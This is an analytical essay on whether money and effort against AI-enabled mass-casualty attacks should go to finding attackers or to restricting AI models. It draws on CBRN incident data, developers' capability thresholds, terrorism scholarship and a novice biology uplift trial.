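# Stopping AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks by targeting attackers or by restricting AI models

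## The two lines of defence and how the question arose

A mass-casualty attack is an act of violence meant to kill or injure a large number of people. Governments have long fought such attacks by looking for the people who plan them. Since 2023, the companies that build large AI models have added a second line of defence by testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon and, where it could, limiting what the model will do for users. Some terrorism scholars think AI's role in the danger gets too much attention, and the disagreement affects where governments and companies should put more money and effort.

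A hypothetical plot helps to show where each line of defence can act. The first stage is intent. A man called Keller comes to hate the people of his city, and within a year he wants to kill as many of them as he can. The second stage is the choice of a weapon. He asks an AI chatbot about using a vehicle, then firearms, then a poison, and settles on the poison. Third, he needs knowledge, because he has never made a poison. Fourth, he needs materials, which he has to buy from someone. The fifth stage is production, and he spends months in a rented garage, mostly failing. The last stage is delivery, when he carries the poison to a crowded place. Keller is a lone actor, a person who plans an attack without direction or help from a group.

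| Stage | Police and intelligence services | Suppliers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Follow up a warning from family or an online contact; run undercover operations | No contact with him yet | Close his account; report him to the police |
| Choice of weapon | Learn of it from an informant | No contact with him yet | Train the model to refuse the comparison |
| Knowledge | See little unless they already watch him | Little role | Refuse, filter answers, or keep the information out of the training data |
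| Materials | Act on tip-offs from sellers | Check who is buying and why; refuse the order; report it | Refuse help with finding sellers |
| Production | Search the garage and arrest him | Notice repeated or odd orders | Refuse help with failed attempts |
| Delivery | Arrest him; guard likely targets | Little role | Little role |

Police have some chance of stopping Keller at every stage, though a slim one in the middle stages if nobody has reported him. Suppliers matter mainly at one stage. AI developers can do most to stop him where he needs something explained, but everything in their column depends on his using a model that its developer runs. He might instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and its developer could then neither monitor nor cut off his use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*,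 points out that a determined user can also remove such a model's safeguards, which leaves the developer with only the measures it took before release. Zhang cites estimates that the best open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

If one seller turns Keller away, he may try another or go back to the vehicle. This switch to another tool, supplier, weapon or target is called displacement, and it can undo much of the benefit of any single barrier.

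### Intent, capability and expected harm

Security analysts commonly define a threat as intent combined with capability, so removing either one removes the threat. Keller is no great threat before he has learned anything, and neither is a skilled chemist who doesn't want to hurt anyone.

Actor-focused countermeasures target the person or group planning an attack, through means such as intelligence work, undercover operations, arrests and suppliers' tip-offs. They address intent by finding the few people who have it and then dissuading them or locking them up. Interdiction means that police stop a plot after it has begun but before it becomes an attack. Model-focused countermeasures limit what an AI model can or will do for anyone. Developers remove training data, train the model to refuse, filter its answers or withhold its release. These measures lower capability for every user, though nearly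 all users have no wish to hurt anybody.

Some measures combine both approaches. Customer screening means checking who a buyer or user is, and why they want a product or service, before supplying it. The supplier withholds capability based on evidence about intent. Trusted access applies the same idea to AI by opening a model's sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A referral is an AI company's report to the police about a user who seems dangerous. The company relies on what it can see of its model's use, and the police then follow up with ordinary police work.

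*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) puts the same idea into a formula for catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people try, the success rate is the chance that a given attempt works, and severity is the harm done when it does. Intent mostly affects the first factor, and capability mostly affects the other two. (Interdiction could fall under the first or the second, depending on how far a plot must go before it counts as an attempt.) If, to use invented numbers, there were ten attempts in a decade, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would be 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200. Police work that halved the attempts would save 100 lives in expectation, and so would a restriction that halved the success rate. The formula therefore favours neither, and the choice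 depends on whether each halving is achievable and on its expense and other drawbacks.

AI could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether a lower knowledge barrier would help attackers succeed, draw in people who would otherwise never have tried, or both. If attempts rose to 15 and the success rate to 4 per cent, expected deaths in the example would triple to 600. If the models gave no real help, expected deaths would stay at 200 and restricting the models would prevent none of them.

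### Capability thresholds

The case for restricting a model depends on its uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from it beyond what other sources provide. Developers estimate uplift with question sets, with experts who probe the model, and with trials that compare people with and without the model. Zhang describes one such trial from March 2026, by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search. This is a large effect on what people can answer, but weaker evidence about what they could build. The trial was not designed to test whether people like them would want to build it.

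Results of this kind feed into capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a written description of something dangerous that a model might be able to do, tied to safeguards that the developer will apply once its tests suggest that a model can do it. Zhang calls the structure a set of nested if-then commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version paired levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. More companies took up the approach at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and by April 2026 Zhang counted twelve developers with published policies. Nearly all of them set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities and for CBRN, meaning chemical, biological,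 radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. GovAI says these policies became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Companies word their thresholds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets its first threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards tied to it include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available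 in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its CBRN level at a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI.

Anthropic explained the threshold in an earlier text. It wrote that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage" and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. This reasoning depends on there being people who already want to do such damage and are held back by a lack of skill.

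A developer may apply safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks with software tools, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the model as High anyway and switch on the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, by Zhang's account, Anthropic similarly could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It rewrote its policy the same month. The current version replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, on the grounds that one company's restraint achieves little if others press on.

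Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the top "Critical" level for cyber capability. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met that level and needed stronger safeguards. This cyber case tells us little about weapons, but it shows that a developer will sometimes declare that a model has passed its highest threshold and still move towards release under tighter controls.

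### The critics' reply

Some critics accept thresholds in principle but complain that they leave out the attacker. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI's High threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training, that is the difference between a hundred newly capable people and a million.

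Zhang makes the complaint systematically, having collected every phrase that describes an attacker from the twelve policies. Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Meta's refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and to well-resourced groups of high-skilled ones. Magic, a smaller developer, is unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Zhang argues that a test can only be realistic relative to a particular attacker, so a developer that hasn't specified one can't say whether its test was realistic. Zhang proposes an attacker profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

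That would make the tests easier to interpret and compare. But all six attributes describe what an attacker can do. They don't cover why anyone would attack or the base rate, which is how common would-be attackers are in the population before any test is applied. Zhang's reform therefore improves the measurement of capability but does little for the measurement of intent.

The terrorism scholars Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that attackers mostly pick weapons that are cheap, easy and at hand, and that money and attention given to AI scenarios are taken from the rest of counterterrorism. They do not discuss developers' thresholds, so the paper is not strictly a reply to the safety policies, but it challenges the policies' underlying assumption that a good many would-be mass killers are held back by a lack of technical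 help.

Developers do consider attackers. Google's thresholds depend on what a model can do, but once Google decides that a model has reached one, it uses evidence about attackers to decide how much protection is enough. It weighs the record of related events, including whether the data suggest that attempted misuse is likely. If the likelihood is low, the safeguards need not be so strong. Google also considers whether rival public models offer the same ability with weaker protection.

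### The question, and two kinds of attack

The dispute is about where the next unit of money and effort should go, given what governments and companies already do. If attackers' intentions and limits drive the risk, should it go to finding those attackers or to restricting models? Someone could believe that detective work has saved far more lives than chatbot refusals and still want the next pound spent on models, because the police have already made the easy gains. Intent may also drive the risk and still be very expensive to find, so the premise alone doesn't settle the question.

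The answer may differ by weapon, since mass-casualty attacks include conventional ones, with guns, explosives or vehicles, as well as CBRN ones. Conventional attacks need little that a model could add, so withholding a model's help probably removes little capability. Glazzard and colleagues themselves say that attackers have rarely used chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely because they are hard to make and deploy. A tool that reduced this difficulty would matter more than one that helped with conventional attacks.

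The developers' thresholds reflect this split. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under its framework, it tracks biological and chemical capability closely and keeps nuclear and radiological capability under study. The framework has no category for conventional attacks, which OpenAI leaves to its ordinary safety rules. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, considers such priorities too narrow. It sees terrorists' use of AI for recruitment and planning as a present threat and wants governments to address it as directly as they do CBRN weapons.

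## The case for spending on actors first

The argument for spending additional money on finding attackers starts from the claim that few people want to kill on a mass scale, and most of those who do lack the skill for anything elaborate. They choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and at hand. If a developer or seller blocks one tool, they still want to kill, whereas an arrest ends the plot whatever weapon they planned to use. On this argument, money spent on finding people guards against more attacks than money spent on restricting any single tool.

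Terrorism scholars have supplied most of the evidence for this argument but rarely follow it to its conclusion. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin come closest, but they don't compare the cost of restricting a model with the cost of a police team. Others accept the argument's early steps but still recommend restricting models.

### Few people want mass casualties, and fewer can cause them

The best public evidence on CBRN plots comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland that collects public reports of people and groups outside governments who have used such weapons or tried to. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counted 593 events between 1990 and 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive. An event may be an attack, a failed attempt, or a plot that the plotters dropped or the police stopped. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempts, about eight a year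 worldwide. The attackers are known to have killed 546 people with CBRN materials and injured at least 5,845. Binder could confirm deaths in only 65 attacks, though for another 28 there is too little public information to tell whether anyone died.

The number of events has also been falling since about 2000, with some interruptions. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events, and every attack that START has recorded since 2021 took place in Russia or Ukraine. At least 122 of the 284 attacks happened during an insurgency. Individuals account for 14.2 per cent of all events, so Keller, who works alone, is not typical.

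Chemicals were involved in 76.9 per cent of events and biological agents in 22.3 per cent. About half of the biological plots involved a toxin, a poison made by a living thing. Unlike an infection, a toxin does not spread from person to person. Since 2011, START has recorded no biological attack or attempt that used anything except a toxin. Binder concluded that the attackers generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill.

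That conclusion rests on incomplete data. A companion database covers 541 individuals, including criminals, who used or sought CBRN weapons. START could establish the education of only 148 of them, and 54 of those had done some postgraduate study, so the group doesn't appear to lack skills. But reporters are probably more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of a diploma, so the 54 may be most of the highly educated people among all 541. The deaths fit Binder's reading better. Twelve people acting alone killed five or more victims each, 203 in all, and START knows of an advanced education for only one of the twelve.

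Large organisations with money and scientists did little better. Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, reviewed their record in September 2026. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it deliberately recruited bright graduates. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Islamic State at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were weaker than those used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, added chlorine to a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the victims were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine.

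Most terrorists may not want a true mass-casualty weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that an epidemic could kill the supporters of even very violent groups. Such groups usually have political goals, and spreading a disease is a poor way to achieve them. The brief makes an exception for cults and for people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society at large and want it to collapse. These people are few, but they have no supporters to protect, so the argument does not apply to them.

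One objection to this history is that the failures happened because the weapons were hard to make, and AI may make them easier. Bergen agrees. He describes at length how officials exaggerated the danger after the September 11 attacks, but concludes that AI and synthetic biology may now give terrorists a real route to mass killing. He cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. None of the viruses was a pathogen. He also cites warnings from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI that some systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Bergen thinks these warnings deserve more trust than those of 2002 because they come from the industry rather than from politicians.

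That last reason is weak. People who run AI companies have their own motives for describing their products as powerful, and the Stanford team had the training and laboratory that a terrorist would lack. Bergen grants that making new viruses still takes special facilities. His point about education is better. In 2006 he and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those with a known university background had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. An engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to grow a pathogen, but Anthropic's first threshold is about help for people with roughly this level of schooling, and a would-be attacker who can follow a technical explanation stands to gain more from an AI model than one who can't.

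There is also a statistical reason not to rely too heavily on the record. It contains 546 known deaths in total, so no attack in it killed a thousand people. If the chance of such an attack had been 2 per cent in each of those 35 years, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. Even at 8 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in twenty. The record therefore rules out the idea that such attacks were ever common, but it is compatible with a risk of one every fifty years, before counting the effect of AI.

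### They use what is cheap, reliable and at hand

Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. They argue that groups with a working method seldom try an unproven one, because a device that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing a new one gives the police more chances to notice.

Bergen compares Omar Mateen with Bruce Ivins. Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. According to the FBI, Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, killed five people in 2001 by posting anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. The comparison shows how many people a man with an ordinary weapon can kill. It is a poorer guide to what an expert could do, because Ivins sent letters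 to particular people and did not attack a crowd.

Glazzard and colleagues build a theory on this preference, starting from the idea of an affordance. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word for what an environment offers an animal or a person. A tree, for instance, may be an escape from a predator, a source of food or a lookout post. A tool's affordances are the things a particular user can do with it, whatever its designer intended. In the 1970s, Provisional IRA bombers adopted a pocket timer sold to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out. A tool may also have a false affordance, meaning that it seems to make something possible but doesn't.

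They then took two published lists of features that make a technology attractive to violent people, 19 in all, and reduced them to three tests. Capability is what the technology can do and what the user believes it can do. Availability is how easily a terrorist can get and use it. Effect is what it achieves, physically and in the minds of an audience. They concede that nobody has tested either list empirically.

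Generative AI is cheap and simple enough to pass the availability test almost everywhere, although only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025. The results on capability are mixed. Chatbots speed up writing propaganda and researching targets, but terrorists could already do both, and the facts a model invents can mislead them. For new attack methods, Glazzard and colleagues found many scenarios but little evidence of a workable path from a prompt to a weapon. On effect, they doubt that more propaganda will persuade many more people when there is already so much content online, and they suspect that jihadist audiences will distrust religious teaching from a machine. They conclude that AI makes terrorists more efficient but has not been shown to give them a significant new capability.

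That was in May 2026, and researchers have since found much more use of AI in real operations. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich found both main factions using AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, keep operations secret and review them afterwards. Former members said this had begun years ago (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). One fighter explained the attraction by saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

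The fighters did not always get accurate guidance from AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* includes a former commander's account of fighters who used AI to copy a film stunt in which motorcycles jump over trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich says Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, though some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

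The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI played some part. The count doesn't show how many of the plotters would have managed just as well with a search engine.

The newer evidence undermines the belief that terrorists are slow to take up AI. The finding about efficiency still mostly holds, since none of these accounts describes a weapon that the users could not have attempted before. This supports the actor-first argument for ordinary attacks. If AI only makes a gunman or a bomber somewhat more competent, and the same information is available elsewhere, removing that information from the models will prevent few attacks.

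Terrorists' preference for easy methods is less reassuring about CBRN weapons than it first appears, because people choose the easiest of the options they have, and those options can change. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose list is one of the two that Glazzard and colleagues used. Her theory is that extremists adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple and available off the shelf. The attacker who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted with smart glasses, then a consumer novelty, because they had become easy to buy and use. If a model ever made a biological weapon that easy, the same theory would predict that some terrorists would turn to it. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that AI alone could do this, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill. Terrorists' past preferences don't show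 how far AI can lower those barriers.

### A blocked tool leaves the intent, and an arrest ends the plot

START's record of abandoned plots is the best support for this step. Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have dropped, 12 led to a conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State gave up on a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to planning a chemical attack before the authorities stopped it. Blocking any one weapon would not have ended that plot, but the arrests did, and they would have worked whichever weapon the men were pursuing at the time.

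The work of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, has the same breadth. In October 2025 its head, Ken McCallum, said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since 2020 and intervened in hundreds of developing threats, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. An officer can follow a suspect without having guessed the weapon in advance, whereas a developer has to guess because it must decide which subjects its model should refuse to discuss.

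But 12 out of 32 is less than half, and START has no confirmation that a conventional plot followed any of the other 20 abandoned plots. Some may have led to one that nobody traced, so the true share could be higher. It is equally possible that many of the plotters gave up, which would protect the public as much as imprisoning them.

Switching weapons can also reduce the harm. A man who fails to get help with a pathogen and buys a gun may still kill dozens of people, but far fewer than a successful epidemic would. This kind of displacement would still be a gain for a policy aimed at the very worst attacks. Binder notes that switching can increase the harm too. A government might prefer that an incompetent plotter keep struggling with a chemical weapon if that plot is more likely to fail or be discovered than a conventional one.

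Arrests have limits too. Arresting the Sydney cell in Australia would not have removed the controller in Syria who gave it orders. Police also have to find plotters before they can arrest them, which is the hard and expensive part. An AI model's refusal can hinder people the police have never heard of, but only if they ask a model that will refuse. For a first-time plotter with no record and no friends likely to talk, that refusal may be the earliest obstacle.

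### What the money buys

If the first three steps hold, money for detectives protects against guns, vehicles, bombs and poisons, while money for model safeguards protects mainly against the few weapons a model might help with. That would strengthen Glazzard and colleagues' complaint that AI scenarios draw money away from the rest of counterterrorism. They add that hostile states and organised criminals may misuse AI more often, and do more damage with it, than terrorists.

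Glazzard and colleagues also worry about what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People hear a frightening claim repeatedly, find it more plausible each time and repeat it themselves, until governments act on it without much evidence. One example is the fear, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. Another is cyberterrorism, which President Obama warned of in 2009. Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

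The Iraq war complicates the case for spending on actors first. As Bergen recounts, the war rested on false stories from defectors and faulty assumptions about who had weapons and who might be given them. Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in it. The government that misjudged these people had enormous intelligence resources. A bad estimate of intent can be as harmful as a bad estimate of what a technology can do.

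Ordinary detective work also has drawbacks that a count of foiled plots leaves out. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian support using AI to sift messages, travel and purchases for signs of terrorism, but they warn that it will cast suspicion on innocent people and could grow into a system of political surveillance. Ideology is an unreliable way to identify attackers. The twelve lone killers in START's files, with their 203 victims, all had criminal motives, so a counterterrorism service looking for extremists would have had no particular reason to look at them.

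A larger difficulty is that the argument is based on the number of attacks, and attacks differ enormously in size. Suppose there are 100 serious plots in a decade. In 97 of them, the plotters use ordinary weapons and kill five people on average. In the other three, they try to use a biological weapon, with a 1 per cent chance each time of killing 50,000 people, or 500 expected deaths per plot. Extra detective work that stops a tenth of all plots saves about 199 lives in expectation, most of them from the three biological plots. A model restriction that cuts the biological plotters' chance of success by a third saves 500. If their chance of success is 0.1 per cent instead, the detectives save about 64 lives and the restriction saves 50. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two measures cost the same. The detectives stop ten plots in both cases, but which measure saves more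 lives depends on the biological plotters' chance of success, which nobody has measured.

The fact that threats come from people doesn't mean that money should go to finding people. Drivers' mistakes cause most car crashes, but governments have still saved many lives by requiring seat belts, because cars were easier to change than drivers. The choice should depend on how much each measure costs and how much harm it prevents, and Glazzard and colleagues estimate neither. Their complaint about diverted money also applies mainly to public budgets. If a developer spent less on its filters, the police would not receive the difference.

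Byman and Subrahmanian accept much of the actor-first argument. They expect terrorists to stick mostly to proven methods and AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. They nevertheless want companies to have some obligation to put guardrails on help with biological and chemical agents, with an independent body to test and audit them, because even a small probability of catastrophe can justify sustained effort. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers and government AI institutes now also treat a major AI-enabled attack of this sort as a credible concern.

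McCallum, whose agency looks for dangerous people, seems to worry about the same thing. In his annual speech in October 2026, he said that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), his greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens.

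## The case for restricting models first

People who would restrict models first can accept that most terrorists will go on using guns, vehicles and bombs. They worry about the rare biological attack that could kill more people than all the others combined, which is also McCallum's greatest fear about AI. They think the public has escaped such an attack mainly because very few people have had both the skill and the wish to carry one out. A capable enough AI model could give the skill to people who already have the wish.

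### Two groups that barely overlap

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in an appendix to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, and developed it later that year in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). He claims that someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, though he grants that experts dispute this for biological ones. Such a person could perhaps also coach a beginner remotely, answering questions and looking at photographs and video of the work. Few people have the training, and very few of those want to use it to kill. But if a model could coach as well as the expert, every user would in effect have an expert adviser.

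Karnofsky cites an estimate, given to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genetic sequence is public. He adds that others might put the number lower. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death and would act on it, and that the rate is the same among trained people. The expected number of people with both the ability and the intent is 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.03. Now suppose a model gives the same ability to 30 million people with some scientific education. Even if nobody's intentions change, the expected number rises to 30.

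Only the 30,000 comes from a source, and the other figures are invented. The assumption that intent is spread evenly may be wrong. Long training and a laboratory job might weed out violent people (though not all of them, as Ivins shows), in which case today's overlap is even smaller and AI would make a larger difference. Not all 30 would succeed, either. A model reaches Karnofsky's threshold when its help gives a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a chance of success above about 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, 30 attempts would produce three successful attacks.

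David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is so little terrorism because most people have no wish to commit it. Transformer adds that the people who do wish to commit it rarely have the deep knowledge required.

The record of failed plots reassures those who would spend on detectives first, but it worries those who would restrict models first, because if attackers' incompetence has been protecting the public, a tool that makes them more competent would weaken that protection.

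Karnofsky acknowledges that the danger depends on how well the rest of society is prepared, and that tight control of key materials, such as manufactured DNA, might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. His reasoning supports reducing attackers' capability, and restricting models is only one way to do that. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he has since joined Anthropic, and so has a stake in the question that he didn't have when he wrote the papers.

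### Restriction without a suspect

If a model refuses to explain Keller's poison, it refuses everyone who asks, so its developer has to know which subjects are dangerous but not which people are. This is a bad tradeoff for ordinary weapons, because thousands of harmless subjects could help a killer. It is a better one for epidemics, because far fewer things can start an epidemic than can kill a crowd.

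Failing to stop an attacker does more harm when the weapon is contagious. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) emphasise that biological agents can copy themselves, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. They also think the attacker has the advantage in biology, since developing a cure for a new pathogen takes much longer than spreading it. Karnofsky points to the Covid-19 pandemic to show the possible scale of the damage. One paper he cites gives 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output.

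Suppose the police stop nine plots out of ten. If ten people plan shootings, the police will miss about one, and that attack will be terrible but limited. If the ten can instead release a contagious agent, the chance of at least one release is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10), and a single release may be enough to cause mass casualties.

The same arithmetic applies to models, though the argument's supporters mention this less often. If ten companies offer equally capable models and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its own from helping an attacker, the chance that all ten succeed is also 35 per cent, and an attacker needs only one to fail. Restriction can therefore reduce the danger of a single catastrophic miss only if it covers nearly every capable model, which depends heavily on whether governments can regulate nearly every developer.

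Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can restrict AI models, at least the most advanced ones, because these need scarce and expensive chips. They compare the chips to uranium, which governments have long kept from terrorists. They want governments to track where the chips go, protect the files that contain the most advanced models, and give AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious use. Watching a few companies and their suppliers is easier than watching billions of people. But the comparison fits the making of a model better than its spread afterwards, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, which isn't true of uranium.

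### The measures and how they work

Developers have five main ways of restricting what a model can or will do.

- They can filter the training data, removing documents on dangerous subjects before training so that the model never learns from them. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that developers might not find all the relevant documents, and that removing them could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Correcting an omission could mean a costly new training run.
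- They can train the model to refuse. The model keeps whatever it has learned, but further training makes it decline dangerous requests. The difficulty is to make it refuse these reliably without also refusing a great many harmless ones, and in 2024 users could still defeat this training.
- They can filter inputs and outputs. A separate program checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks what looks dangerous. The developer can improve the filter after release without retraining the model.
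- They can stage or withhold a release. A new model may go first to a small group of checked users, or the public may never get it. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back from the public because of its abilities in cyberattack.
- They can protect the model's weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. Somebody who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so a theft would undo most of the other protections. Anthropic's first policy aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive even for governments.

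Karnofsky would require these protections only once a model reaches a tripwire, his word for a capability threshold, so developers would avoid the burden of applying them to weaker models. To test the protections, a team, ideally from outside the company, would try to get dangerous help from the model. The developer would accept the protections only if the team failed.

### Government steps in 2026

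Until 2026, most law on the subject dealt with disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risk, and the EU's AI Act requires similar documentation. Zhang concluded in June that governments had mostly enforced transparency and had not prescribed particular protections. British and American government bodies had described limiting the release of open-weight models as one of the strongest available safeguards, but there was no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

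The US government was by then becoming more directly involved. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

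These events support the claim that governments can reach developers quickly. A single department took two models off the market, and it could not have acted on their millions of users one at a time. The events provide much less evidence about whether a government will choose the right models. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether its decisions reflected the risk of an attack.

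### What novices achieve with a model's help

The largest public laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August.

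Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The details are more favourable to AI than that result. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the range ran from 0.74, which would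 mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

The trial was also too small, given how hard the tasks proved. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

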